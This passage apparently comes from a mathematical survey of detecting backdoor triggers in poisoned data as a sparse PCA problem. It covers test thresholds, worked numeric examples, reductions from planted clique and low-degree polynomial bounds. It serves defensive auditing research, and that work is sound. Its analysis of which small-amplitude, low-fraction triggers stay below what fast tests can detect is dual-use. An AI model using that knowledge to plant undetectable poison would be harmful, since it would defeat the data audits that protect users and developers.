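In *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, Iakovidis and Pensia (2026) reduced the time further. Once the matrix is available, their algorithm takes about d² steps when k grows more slowly than any power of d. It either certifies that no k-sparse direction has variance above 2, or returns evidence of a direction or relaxed matrix with variance of at least 1. Any other fixed factor above 1 works in place of 2. The number of samples still has to grow like k² log d, so an auditor gets an answer sooner but can't detect weaker triggers.

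### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose d = n = 10,000, k = 25 and ε = 0.02, so about 200 samples carry the trigger. The spike strength is then θ = 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 × a² = 0.49a². The table omits all constants in the thresholds and running times.

| Test | Smallest θ | Smallest a | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.12 | 0.50 | more than 10⁷⁴ |
| Covariance thresholding | 0.43 | 0.93 | 10¹² (nd²) |
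| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.43 | 0.94 | 10¹⁶ (d⁴) |
| Diagonal thresholding | 0.76 | 1.24 | 10⁸ (nd) |
| Top eigenvalue | 1.00 | 1.43 | 10⁹ (nd log n) |

The first row is the information limit, √(k log(d/k)/n). The two 0.43 entries use log(2 + d/k²) and log(2 + d/k² + d/n), respectively, because log(d/k²) would be zero at k = √d.

Because the spike strength θ grows with the square of the trigger amplitude a, the diagonal test needs a spike about six times as strong as exhaustive search does, but an amplitude only two and a half times as large. In general, the gap in amplitude grows like the fourth root of k. The gap in sample size is much larger, since at a fixed spike strength the diagonal test needs on the order of k times as many samples.

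The constants change some of these numbers considerably. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error. On clean data, the largest of the 10,000 empirical variances stays below about 1.064 with 95% probability. For at least one of the 25 touched coordinates to exceed this level 95% of the time, each must have a true variance of about 1.046, which corresponds to θ ≈ 1.14 and a ≈ 1.53 rather than 0.76 and 1.24. The limit for the top eigenvalue has no hidden constant, but reliable detection at this sample size requires a θ somewhat above 1. The two tests are therefore about equally good here, despite their order in the table.

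Berthet and Rigollet's guarantee for exhaustive search starts at θ ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.12 if we ignore constants. Their bounds for the diagonal test and the semidefinite relaxation give about 2.8 and 2.7. These are worst-case guarantees, and the tests probably do better in practice. If we ignore constants, a trigger with θ = 0.5 lies in the hard region between the thresholds for exhaustive search and the diagonal test, but no theorem cited here guarantees that even exhaustive search would find it at this sample size. The ratio between these two thresholds is somewhat more stable than the thresholds themselves. The diagonal test's threshold is 6.2 times that of exhaustive search if we ignore constants, and 3.6 times if we compare the guarantees.

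The example also shows how much fast tests depend on single coordinates looking odd. The empirical variance of one coordinate has a standard deviation of √(2/n), or 0.014. At the nominal threshold of the diagonal test, a coordinate in the trigger has an excess variance of 0.030, about twice this noise. For covariance thresholding, the excess is 0.017, too small to notice in a single coordinate. At the information limit, it is 0.005, about a third of the noise. So a fast test can find a trigger when no individual coordinate looks suspicious, but for k below √d, it fails if the effect on each coordinate is far smaller than the noise in that coordinate's variance.

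### Paying for sensitivity with time

Between the diagonal test, which considers single coordinates, and exhaustive search, which considers sets of k, there is a whole family of tests. Ding and colleagues analysed a search over sets of t coordinates, for any t from 1 to about k:

1. List all vectors u that have t entries equal to +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.
2. Compute uᵀΣ̂u for each of them and keep the largest value.
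3. Report a trigger if this value exceeds t(1 + θt/(2k)).

On clean data, uᵀΣ̂u is close to t for any fixed u. If u is supported on t of the touched coordinates with the right signs, and the trigger shifts all of them equally, the value is close to t(1 + θt/k). The threshold is halfway between these two values.

Relative to the clean value, the signal θt/k is t times as large as for a single coordinate. The number of candidates also rises, to at most (2d)ᵗ, but the union bound depends only on the logarithm of this number. The noise therefore grows from about √(log d/n) to √(t log d/n), a factor of √t. The signal gains a factor of t and the noise a factor of √t, so the threshold falls to about

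θ ≈ k√(log d/(tn)).

With t = 1 this is the diagonal test, and with t = k it comes close to the information limit. It runs in time d^O(t).

In the example, each increase in t has the following effect. The last two columns are for a variant that Ding and colleagues also describe. It computes the top eigenvalue of the block for each set of t coordinates, so it doesn't have to try different signs.

| t | Smallest θ | Smallest a | Sets to check | Time at a billion sets per second |
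|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.05 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 0.05 seconds |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 minutes |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 days |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 26 years |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 44,000 years |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 6 × 10⁷⁴ | 2 × 10⁵⁸ years |

The times exclude computing Σ̂, which takes about 10¹² steps. Once Σ̂ is computed, running the search with t = 2 or t = 3 adds little time. Each further coordinate multiplies the search time by a factor in the thousands and lowers the detection threshold by less than the one before. Halving the detectable θ takes t = 4, and halving the detectable amplitude takes t = 16.

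Constants matter here too. The theorem of Ding and colleagues requires θ to be at least 5k√(log d/(tn)) when all shifts are equal in size. In the example, this bound is 3.8 for t = 1 and drops to 0.76 only at t = 25. The constant does not change the factor of √t between the rows.

For k close to √d, covariance thresholding already avoids the logarithmic factor, so this search over sets needs t of order log d to match it. The running time is then d^O(log d), which grows faster than any polynomial. *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (Novikov, 2023) gives an algorithm that combines the advantages of both methods. It guesses t touched coordinates and their signs, then keeps only the coordinates that have a large empirical covariance with the guess. If the guess is right, this step keeps nearly all the touched coordinates and removes most of the others. Ordinary PCA on the much smaller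 remaining matrix can then find v. The algorithm repeats this for every guess, cuts each resulting vector down to its largest entries, and returns the one with the largest empirical variance.

When n is at least of order d, the threshold of this algorithm is about

θ ≈ (k/√(tn))·√log(2 + td/k²),

again in time n·d^O(t). Suppose that k is close to √d and θ is 1% of what covariance thresholding needs. A large but fixed t is then enough, and the running time remains polynomial. The result is mainly of theoretical interest at the sizes in the example. It requires k to be at least a constant times t·log²d, and log²d is already about 85 for d = 10,000, so the theorem doesn't cover k = 25.

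### A sliding price

For any fixed t, d^O(t) is polynomial in d, so polynomial-time tests can lower the threshold by any constant factor, as long as it stays above the information limit. The efficient threshold is therefore the scaling of θ with n, d and k that keeps the required t bounded, not a particular value such as 0.76. The hard region starts where t must grow with the problem size.

Inside the hard region, the cost rises gradually. Solving the threshold formula of Ding and colleagues for t gives

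t ≈ k² log d/(nθ²).

Just below the efficient threshold, t is small and the search takes only slightly longer than a polynomial-time test. Near the information limit, t approaches k and the search is almost exhaustive. In between, the running time is typically subexponential, growing faster than any polynomial in d but much more slowly than the time needed to try every set of k coordinates. Ding and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm achieves a substantially better trade-off.

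For a trigger with small ε, θ is about εka², and k cancels again:

t ≈ log d/(nε²a⁴).

The amount of joint guessing the auditor needs, t, therefore depends on the poison fraction and the amplitude, but not on the number of coordinates the trigger touches, k, as long as t < k < √d. Halving the poison fraction quadruples t, and halving the amplitude multiplies it by 16. Because t is in the exponent of the running time, even moderate changes like these can turn a search of a few minutes into an infeasible one.

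More data can reduce the computing time needed, but only if the poison fraction stays the same, in which case doubling n halves t. If the number of poisoned samples is instead fixed at m, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, then ε = m/n and t ≈ n log d/(m²a⁴), so every additional clean sample makes the search harder. With 250 poisoned samples, an amplitude of 3 and 10,000 coordinates, the diagonal test is sufficient up to about 550,000 samples, if we ignore constants. At 5.5 million samples, a test that uses the covariance would have to search over about 3 × 10³³ sets of 10 coordinates.

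## Hardness by reduction from planted clique

The fast tests described so far all fail at roughly the same spike strength, possibly just because nobody has found a better test. The main reason to suspect a real barrier is that a fast test for spikes well below the efficient threshold would also solve the planted clique problem.

### Hiding a clique in a random graph

The planted clique problem is to decide, from a graph alone, whether someone has added a clique to it. The graph starts with N vertices, and a fair coin toss for each pair determines whether the two are joined. To plant a clique, someone then picks K of the vertices at random and joins every pair among them.

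The largest clique that occurs by chance in a random graph has about 2 log₂ N vertices, so a planted clique can be detected if K is somewhat larger than that. Checking every set of about 2 log₂ N vertices takes N^O(log N) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

Fast algorithms need far larger cliques. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) lists the main ones. The simplest counts each vertex's neighbours. A vertex normally has about N/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √N/2, and belonging to the clique adds about K/2. The clique's members therefore stand out once K exceeds a constant times √(N log N). This is the graph version of diagonal thresholding, because it looks at one vertex at a time. Another method uses the largest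 eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, with +1 for each joined pair of vertices and −1 for every other pair, to detect cliques of more than about √N vertices. In a graph with a million vertices, exhaustive search can detect cliques of about 40 vertices or more, while the eigenvalue test needs cliques of about 1,000.

A polynomial-time algorithm can find planted cliques smaller than √N by any constant factor. It guesses s vertices and keeps only the vertices joined to all of them. If the guessed vertices are all in the clique, nearly the whole clique remains, but only about N/2ˢ of the other vertices do. The ratio of the clique size K to the square root of the number of vertices then rises by a factor of 2^(s/2). With s = 2 the ratio doubles, and it takes about N random guesses to find two vertices in the clique. But to reach a clique of N^(1/2−c) vertices, s has to grow like 2c log₂ N, which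 makes the running time quasi-polynomial. The search over sets of t coordinates is limited in the same way, since any fixed t improves only the constant.

The planted clique conjecture, as stated in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019), is that no polynomial-time algorithm does better than random guessing if K stays below N^(1/2−c) for some fixed c > 0. This means that the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any such algorithm add up to at least 1 in the limit.

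### How a reduction transfers hardness

An average-case reduction is a fast algorithm that turns one random problem into another. Here it has to turn a random graph into clean data and a graph with a planted clique into data with a sparse spike. The input doesn't include which kind of graph it is or where any clique is, so the algorithm must apply the same steps in both cases.

Suppose such a map exists, and let δ be the total variation distance between its output on graphs without a planted clique and true clean data, plus the distance between its output on graphs with one and true spiked data. Applying the map to a graph and running a spike detector on the output then gives a clique detector, whose two error probabilities sum to at most δ more than the spike detector's do on true data. If the spike detector's errors sum to 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the clique detector's errors sum to at most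 0.15. The conjecture rules out a fast clique detector with such low error on large graphs, so the fast spike detector can't exist either.

Average-case reductions are harder to build than worst-case ones. Both must output a valid instance with the same answer, but an average-case reduction must also reproduce the noise of the target problem almost exactly.

The reduction goes only from planted clique to sparse PCA. A fast algorithm for finding small planted cliques would weaken or remove this evidence for the hard region, but it would not necessarily give a fast algorithm for sparse PCA. Brennan and Bresler list a reduction from sparse PCA to planted clique among their open questions.

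### From a graph to a poisoned data set

Berthet and Rigollet gave the first reduction that covers all polynomial-time tests in 2013. It starts from a graph with 2m vertices and treats one part of its adjacency matrix as a table of data:

1. Pick n vertices at random to serve as samples and m other vertices to serve as coordinates.
2. For each sample and coordinate, write +1 if the two vertices are joined and −1 if they are not.
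3. Add d − m coordinates filled with random signs, and shuffle the order of samples and coordinates.
4. Multiply each sample by its own random sign.

Without a clique, each entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. With a clique of K vertices, each sample comes from a clique vertex with probability K/(2m). In such a sample, the clique's coordinates all have the same sign. All remaining entries are still random.

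The result closely resembles a poisoned data set with poison fraction ε = K/(2m), in which the trigger makes the touched coordinates agree. The random sign in the last step removes the shift in the mean that an ordinary trigger would cause. Any two touched coordinates have covariance ε, so the variance along a direction that weights k of them equally is 1 + ε(k−1). The spike strength is therefore

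θ = (k−1)K/(2m).

If K is just below √(2m) and n is a fixed fraction of m, then θ is of order k/√n, which is the efficient threshold without its logarithmic factor.

The samples are not quite independent, because drawing one clique vertex leaves fewer for the next draw. This effect is small if the graph has many more vertices than there are samples. For an error tolerance of 5%, the proof uses at least 1,600 vertices per sample, which keeps the distance from independent samples below 1%.

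Berthet and Rigollet conclude that, if the clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can detect spikes with strength of order √(k^α/n), for any fixed α below 2. Detecting a spike means keeping both error probabilities below a fixed tolerance, such as 5%. The theorem assumes that d is larger than n, that k is at most d^0.49, and that k grows at least as fast as some small power of n, because exhaustive search is fast when k is fixed. As α approaches 2, the required strength approaches k/√n, so a fast test needs a spike about √k times as strong as exhaustive search does.

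This theorem applies to tests that must work for the same broad family of distributions as Berthet and Rigollet's general result on exhaustive search. The family requires only that empirical variances stay close to the true ones, and it includes sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The random signs belong to the family but are far from Gaussian. Every entry squares to 1, so every empirical variance is exactly 1 with or without a clique, and diagonal thresholding can't detect the clique. In the Gaussian spike model, by contrast, the touched coordinates have larger variances. The theorem doesn't rule out a test that relies on the exact Gaussian shape, since such a test could fail on the signs and still find Gaussian spikes.

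The family is also broad in that it requires only that some direction with at most k nonzero entries has a variance of at least 1 + θ. In the proof, the clique affects hundreds of times more coordinates than k, so the hard data sets are less sparse than one would expect from the theorem's k.

Berthet and Rigollet argue that a useful test should work across such a family, and an auditor with real data would probably agree. But the theorem is asymptotic, and its constants make it uninformative at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 10,000 and k = 25, the graph would need 16 million vertices. A clique at the threshold of 4,000 vertices would give a θ of about 0.006, well below the information limit of 0.12 in the earlier example.

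### Why exact Gaussian data are harder to reach

Converting each sample of signs separately into a Gaussian one cannot repair the reduction, as Brennan and Bresler explain. A single sample from the planted graph differs from a clean one only if its vertex belongs to the clique, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most K/N, or about 1/√N at the clique threshold. No processing can increase this distance. In the Gaussian model, the distance between the distributions of a spiked sample and a clean one is of order θ. A map that handles samples one at a time could therefore only produce spikes with θ of order 1/√N. When n is about as large as N, these spikes are below the information limit, where no test works.

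The two models have the same covariance, but in poisoned data it comes from a few very unusual samples, while in Gaussian data every sample is slightly unusual. So a reduction to the Gaussian model has to mix the samples with one another.

Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018), in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, reduced planted clique to sparse PCA using a random rotation. They replaced the entries of the adjacency matrix with Gaussian numbers that have a slightly higher mean inside the clique, then rotated the matrix at random across its samples. The rotation spreads the clique's pattern over all the samples but does not change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise. This gives hardness for θ up to about k²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

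Gao, Ma and Zhou reached the same bound in 2017 with a different construction, which was the first to produce exactly Gaussian data. According to Brennan and Bresler, the 2017 result applies to tests that must handle a range of spikes, whereas the 2018 result also covers a single spike distribution with fixed k and θ. The 2018 result is stronger in this respect because its bound holds even for the easier task of handling one distribution.

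Both bounds are weak for small triggers. The efficient threshold is k/√n, and k²/n is its square, so k²/n is much smaller unless k is close to √n. With n = 10,000 and k = 25, the information limit without its logarithm, √(k/n), is 0.05, while k²/n is 0.06 and k/√n is 0.25. The reductions therefore explain only the part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.06. When k is below n^(1/3), k²/n is lower than the information limit and the reductions explain none of the gap.

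The 2018 paper settles the case of wide triggers. If k is well above √n and d is at most a constant times n, its reduction gives hardness for θ up to about 1, and known fast tests succeed above that level.

### Mapping to the covariance matrix first

Brennan and Bresler attribute the weak bound to the choice of target. A clique is sparse along both the rows and the columns of the adjacency matrix, but a table of spiked samples is sparse only along its coordinates, since every sample contains some of the spike. Turning a graph directly into samples therefore loses the sparsity along one of the two axes.

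A rough calculation shows how much this costs. Scale the noise so that each entry has variance 1, and measure the signal by the sum of its squared entries. A clique of k vertices has a signal of about k². In n Gaussian samples, the spike contributes about nθ. A reduction that preserves the signal therefore gives nθ ≈ k², or

θ ≈ k²/n.

Now compare the graph with the rescaled covariance matrix √n(Σ̂ − I). Its noise entries have a variance of about 1, and its planted part is √n·θvvᵀ, whose squared entries add up to nθ². Setting this equal to k² gives

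θ ≈ k/√n.

This matches the efficient threshold up to logarithms. The empirical covariance matrix, like the adjacency matrix, has its signal in a small square block.

The difficulty is that the entries of Σ̂ depend on one another, while the edges of a random graph are independent. Brennan and Bresler proceed as follows:

1. They place the adjacency matrix inside a slightly larger one and fill in the diagonal. This is necessary because a graph has no information on its diagonal, whereas a spike raises the variances there.
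2. They split the result into three weaker copies with independent noise and make the entries Gaussian.
3. They use one copy for the spike and the other two for the cross terms, which arise in Σ̂ because each sample multiplies signal by noise.
4. They add the pieces to get a matrix distributed almost exactly like nΣ̂.
5. They multiply the square root of this matrix by a random matrix with orthonormal rows, which produces n samples, and then add clean coordinates until there are d.

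The fifth step starts from an empirical covariance matrix Σ̂ and generates independent samples with true covariance I + θvvᵀ. This is possible because Gaussian samples have no preferred orientation across the sample axis. Given Σ̂, that orientation is uniformly random, so the reduction can draw one without needing existing samples.

The fourth step relies on a theorem about random matrices. If n is much larger than the cube of the number of coordinates, the entries of a clean empirical covariance matrix are jointly almost indistinguishable from independent Gaussians. With fewer samples, the total variation distance between the two distributions tends to 1. The reduction therefore needs n to be much larger than N³, which limits the triggers it can cover.

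### Two theorems with different ranges

The first theorem of Brennan and Bresler uses this construction. Choose any α between 0 and 1/2, and assume only that no fast algorithm detects cliques of up to about N^α vertices. Then no polynomial-time test beats a coin toss in the exact Gaussian model if, up to constants,

- θ is at most k/√(n log n),
- k is at most n^(α/3), and
- k is at most d^α.

In the new reduction, a weaker assumption reduces the range of k but does not weaken the bound on θ. Earlier reductions lost their tight bounds at every k as soon as α was below 1/2, and they showed no gap for α of 1/3 or less. The new reduction makes the clique's size the trigger's size, and n can be chosen separately, as large as the reduction needs.

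Even a modest improvement in sparse PCA could greatly improve the detection of planted cliques. If a fast test beat the efficient threshold by more than logarithmic factors for very sparse spikes of every size, it would detect cliques of N^α vertices for every fixed α > 0.

However, even if cliques are hard to find up to size √N, the theorem covers only triggers with k up to about n^(1/6), which is fewer than five coordinates for 10,000 samples. Covering a trigger on 25 coordinates would take about 240 million samples, or about 4 trillion if cliques were hard to find only up to size N^(1/3).

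The second theorem covers larger triggers but needs the full conjecture. It applies when d is at least n and k is well below √n, and it again gives hardness for θ up to about k/√n. The proof reuses the random rotation, which loses nothing when the trigger touches about √n coordinates and θ is about 1, because k²/n and k/√n are then equal. Starting from that case, Brennan and Bresler randomly keep some of the coordinates and replace the rest with clean noise. If a share q of the touched coordinates survives, their number falls to q√n and the spike strength to about q. With k = q√n, the new strength is about k/√n.

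The survivors are chosen at random, so their number varies by around √k, and the spike strength varies by a similar proportion. The theorem therefore covers only tests that tolerate this variation. This hardly restricts an auditor, who would not know k and θ that precisely.

The following table compares the reductions, without logarithmic factors.

| Reduction | Data | Hard for θ up to about | Main conditions |
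|---|---|---|---|
| Berthet and Rigollet | Broad sub-Gaussian family | k/√n | k below √n and √d |
| Gao, Ma and Zhou | Gaussian, range of spikes | k²/n | k below √n and √d |
| Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel | Gaussian | k²/n | k below √n and √d |
| Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel | Gaussian, range of spikes | 1 | k above √n, d at most of order n |
| Brennan and Bresler, first theorem | Gaussian | k/√n | k below n^(α/3) and d^α |
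| Brennan and Bresler, second theorem | Gaussian, k and θ vary slightly | k/√n | k below √n, d at least n |

### Gaps in the coverage

*Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation* (Bresler and Harbuzova, 2025) reviews how much of the conjectured hard region these reductions cover when n is at least of order d. They cover all of it if n is about as large as d, or if n is at least about d³. Between these two cases, they cover only triggers with k up to about n^(1/6).

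Many real data sets fall in between. With 10,000 pixels and a million images, n is d^1.5, and the proven range ends at triggers of about 10 pixels. Exhaustive search and the known fast tests also have different thresholds for much larger triggers, but the reductions from planted clique do not yet show that this difference is unavoidable.

Bresler and Harbuzova also built the first reductions that start from sparse PCA. These reductions map it to the spiked Wigner model, a single symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian noise with a sparse spike added. Reductions in the other direction already existed, so in part of the parameter range the two problems are now equally hard, and a faster algorithm for either would give a faster algorithm for the other. This holds whether or not the clique conjecture is true, and also for running times above polynomial. Researchers can therefore study the simpler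 matrix model and apply their conclusions to sparse PCA, at least where n is much larger than d³.

The clique conjecture also can't rule out spike detectors that run in quasi-polynomial time, because exhaustive search finds planted cliques in that time. Brennan and Bresler therefore start from a harder problem, in which the hidden group has more connections than average but isn't a full clique. No quasi-polynomial algorithm is known for this problem when the difference in density shrinks like N^(−c) for a small c. If none exists, their first reduction also rules out quasi-polynomial tests for spikes slightly below the efficient threshold, at about k/n^(1/2+c/3).

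### What a vanishing advantage means

A test's advantage is the probability that it reports a trigger in poisoned data minus the probability that it reports one in clean data. This equals 1 minus the sum of the test's two error probabilities. The advantage is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. The theorems of Brennan and Bresler imply that the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to 0 as the problem grows, in the hard region they cover.

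Cryptographers usually require a stronger condition, that the advantage be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below the reciprocal of every polynomial in N. Planted clique does not meet this standard, because an algorithm that just counts edges and reports a clique when there are more than usual has an advantage of order K²/N. A planted clique adds about K²/4 edges to the graph, and the number of edges in a random graph has a standard deviation of about N/√8.

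In a graph with a million vertices, a planted clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges, while the standard deviation of the edge count is about 354,000. Counting edges therefore gives an advantage of roughly 0.3 percentage points, which is useless for judging one graph. But given 200,000 independent graphs of this kind, either all random or all with planted cliques, one could add up their edges and tell which it is with an error probability of about 6% each way. If the advantage were negligible, no polynomial number of graphs would be enough to do this.

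Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on edge counting's advantage of K²/N by a factor of N^γ, for any fixed γ > 0. This result assumes that each vertex joins the clique independently, so the clique's size varies slightly around K. For a clique of exactly K vertices, their bound on the advantage is weaker, about √(K³/N), and is informative only when K is below N^(1/3).

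The proof turns a weak detector into a strong one by running it on the subgraphs induced by many random subsets of a large graph's vertices. A planted clique shrinks in proportion, so each subgraph is again a planted clique problem. If the weak detector's advantage is clearly above K²/N, averaging its answers reveals even a slight tendency to report a clique. This gives a detector that almost never errs, which contradicts the conjecture.

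Hirahara and Shimizu show that eleven formulations of the conjecture are equivalent, including one about finding the clique instead of detecting it. If the conjecture holds, the probability that a fast algorithm finds a clique of N^(1/2−c) vertices is negligible in the cryptographic sense. Detection is different, because a fast algorithm can always do slightly better than guessing at whether a clique exists.

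These sharp bounds do not carry over to spiked data because the reductions add their own error, δ. A spike detector with advantage A gives a clique detector with an advantage of at least A − δ, so the conjecture only limits A to slightly more than δ. In the second theorem of Brennan and Bresler, the bound on δ includes a constant times K/√N. For a clique of N^0.4 vertices, K/√N tends to 0 slowly and is still 0.25 in a graph of a million vertices. A fast test with a 25% advantage at that size would not contradict the conjecture. An auditor can also expect faint signs of the spike in the data, such as the slightly raised total variance that Perry and colleagues mention.

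The theorems show that if planted clique is hard, the advantage of every polynomial-time test eventually becomes small along every sequence of growing problems in the covered range. They do not establish how large the data must be before this happens, so they do not rule out a test that works well on a particular data set of 10,000 samples.

### The conjecture in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, Kunisky and Mao wrote that no polynomial-time algorithm was yet known for planted cliques whose size grows more slowly than √N. The conjecture that none exists rests on a long record of failed attempts and on proofs that particular types of algorithm fail.

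Kunisky and Mao's paper lowers the constant in front of √N. Previously, the best algorithm with a running time close to N², the size of the graph, needed cliques of about 0.61√N vertices. Their algorithm counts small tree-like patterns of edges and non-edges, using fast matrix multiplication to speed up the counting. It detects and finds cliques of 0.332√N vertices in about N^2.37 steps, where earlier methods took about N³. For cliques of 0.076√N vertices, the exponent drops from 5 to about 4.2. In a graph of a million vertices, a clique of that size has 76 vertices, and finding it still takes about 10²⁵ steps.

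None of these algorithms contradicts the conjecture, because each needs a clique of at least a fixed multiple of √N vertices. A polynomial-time algorithm that detected cliques of N^0.4 vertices would refute it, and Brennan and Bresler's second theorem would then rest on a false assumption. If cliques of up to N^0.3 vertices remained hard to detect, their first theorem would still give tight hardness for triggers on up to about n^0.1 coordinates, which is only about four for a million samples.

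## Evidence from low-degree polynomials

The reductions from planted clique don't cover all of the hard region, and they rest on a conjecture about a different problem. Other evidence comes from analyzing sparse PCA directly. Tests that compute a low-degree polynomial in the data form a large class, and all of them provably fail below roughly the efficient threshold. Extending this result to all fast algorithms also requires a conjecture, which turned out to be false in its general form.

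### Polynomials as tests

A data set of n samples with d coordinates each is a list of nd numbers. A polynomial in these numbers is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of factors in any product, counting repeats. The sum of their squares, for example, has degree 2. A degree-D test computes a polynomial f of degree at most D and reports a trigger if the result exceeds a threshold.

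As before, let P be the distribution of clean data and Q the distribution of data with a randomly chosen spike. Wein counts a polynomial as successful if the gap between its means under P and Q becomes much larger than its standard deviation under either. A threshold halfway between the two means then makes both error probabilities vanish, by Chebyshev's inequality. To rule this out for every polynomial of degree D, it is enough to bound a simpler ratio, the low-degree advantage:

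Adv(D) = the maximum of E_Q[f] / √(E_P[f²]) over all polynomials f of degree at most D.

This is the mean under the spike divided by the root mean square on clean data, whereas the advantage in the planted clique results was a difference between two probabilities. The constant polynomial f = 1 has ratio 1, so Adv(D) is never below 1. √(Adv(D)² − 1) is easier to interpret, because it is the most the spike can move the mean of a degree-D polynomial, measured in standard deviations on clean data. If it stays bounded as the problem grows, no degree-D polynomial succeeds in Wein's sense.

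A polynomial of degree D in nd variables has roughly (nd)^D terms, so computing it term by term takes time d^O(D) when n is at most a power of d. This suggests a rule of thumb that degree D corresponds to a running time of about d^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The count of terms shows only that a polynomial of degree D can be computed in about this time. The converse, that an algorithm with this running time can do no better than a polynomial of about degree D, is a much stronger claim. Some polynomials of very high degree, such as the determinant, are quick to compute, so the rule assumes that such shortcuts don't help with the problem at hand.

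For polynomial-time algorithms, the usual benchmark is a degree slightly above log d, such as (log d)^1.1. A constant degree is too low, because some of the best fast tests correspond to polynomials whose degree grows like log d.

### The fast tests as polynomials

The trace of a high power of the empirical covariance matrix Σ̂ is a polynomial in the data and a good substitute for the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, which is not a polynomial. The trace of Σ̂ᵐ equals the sum of the m-th powers of all d eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue dominates this sum when m is large.

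In the earlier case with d = n and θ = 2, the largest eigenvalue is about 4.5 with a spike and 4 without. With d = 10,000, clean data give a sum of at most about 10,000 · 4ᵐ, and the spike alone contributes 4.5ᵐ. The spike's term exceeds this bound once m reaches 79. Each entry of Σ̂ has degree 2 in the data, so this polynomial has degree 158. In general, detecting a spike this way requires m of order log d if the spike raises the top eigenvalue by a fixed percentage, which is where the benchmark comes from. If the percentage shrinks as the problem grows, the required degree rises.

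Diagonal thresholding takes the largest of the d excess variances Σ̂ᵢᵢ − 1. A polynomial can likewise replace this maximum by raising each excess variance to an even power m and summing the results. If the excess variance of one touched coordinate exceeds the largest noise value by a fixed factor, its term outweighs the other d − 1 combined once m is a large enough multiple of log d.

Ding and colleagues note that, conversely, a bound on the low-degree advantage formally implies that a general class of eigenvalue methods fails, including ones that first build a new matrix from low-degree polynomials of the data. The bounds rule out separation by means and standard deviations, but a polynomial that occasionally takes huge values might fail that criterion and still give the right answer nearly always when compared with a threshold. Wein lists closing this gap as an important open question but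 knows of no natural problem where it matters.

### Cutting off the second moment

The low-degree advantage has an exact formula. Choose polynomials h₀, h₁, … of degree at most D that are orthonormal on clean data, meaning that E_P[hᵢhⱼ] is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and that together can express every polynomial of that degree. For independent Gaussian coordinates, products of the classical Hermite polynomials do this. Write f as the sum of cᵢhᵢ. Then E_P[f²] is the sum of the cᵢ², and E_Q[f] is the sum of cᵢE_Q[hᵢ]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice of coefficients gives

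Adv(D)² = the sum of (E_Q[hᵢ])² over all i.

Without a limit on the degree, this sum is the second moment of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that located the information limit. For the spiked model, the second moment was the average of (1 − θ²⟨v,v′⟩²)^(−n/2) over two independent sparse directions v and v′. Limiting the degree to D means expanding this expression in powers of θ²⟨v,v′⟩² and keeping only the powers up to D/2. In Ding and colleagues' calculation, the j-th term is approximately

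((n/2)ʲ / j!) · θ²ʲ · E[⟨v,v′⟩²ʲ],

as long as j is well below √n.

In the hard region, the full second moment is enormous because of rare draws in which v and v′ are nonzero on nearly the same coordinates. Each of these draws contributes an exponential, and the degree cutoff keeps only its first few terms, which are usually too small to make up for the draws' rarity. Low-degree polynomials do not get the benefit that exhaustive search gets from these draws.

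### Where the two thresholds come from

Suppose that v has k nonzero entries of ±1/√k, with random positions and signs. The average of ⟨v,v′⟩² is then 1/d, so the term for j = 1 is

nθ²/(2d).

This term equals the squared shift, in standard deviations, that a spike causes in the sum of all squared entries. On clean data the sum has a standard deviation of √(2nd), and a spike raises its mean by nθ, so the shift is θ√(n/(2d)) standard deviations. The sum is therefore the best degree-2 test, and at θ = √(d/n) it shifts by only 0.71 standard deviations.

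When k is well above √d, two random directions share many coordinates, so their overlap is a sum of many random signs and behaves like a Gaussian variable with variance 1/d. Substituting the Gaussian moments gives a value of about (nθ²/d)ʲ/√(πj) for term j. These terms shrink geometrically if θ is below √(d/n) and grow exponentially if θ is above it. This threshold matches that of the top-eigenvalue test, including the constant.

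When k is well below √d, two directions usually share nothing. They share exactly one coordinate with probability about k²/d, and the overlap is then ±1/k. These draws contribute

(k²/d) · (nθ²/(2k²))ʲ / j!

to term j. The factor k²/d is the price of the coincidence, and the rest grows with j only if nθ²/(2k²) is large enough, which means that θ must be at least of order k/√n.

For a fixed j, the second factor has to make up for d/k², so θ must exceed k/√n by a factor of about (d/k²)^(1/(2j)). This factor is a power of d unless k is close to √d. Once j reaches about log d, the power of d shrinks to a constant. The factorial takes its place, because the j-th root of j! is about j/e. The requirement becomes that nθ²/(2k²) is of order log d, or

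θ ≈ k√(log d/n),

which is the threshold of diagonal thresholding. The logarithm therefore has the same origin here as in the union bound, where it paid for checking d coordinates.

With d = n = 10,000 and k = 25, the contribution of a single shared coordinate reaches 1 at θ = 1.41 for j = 1, at 0.84 for j = 2, and at 0.74 for j = 4. For larger j, the factorial dominates and the required θ rises again. The minimum is close to 0.76, the value from the diagonal test's formula.

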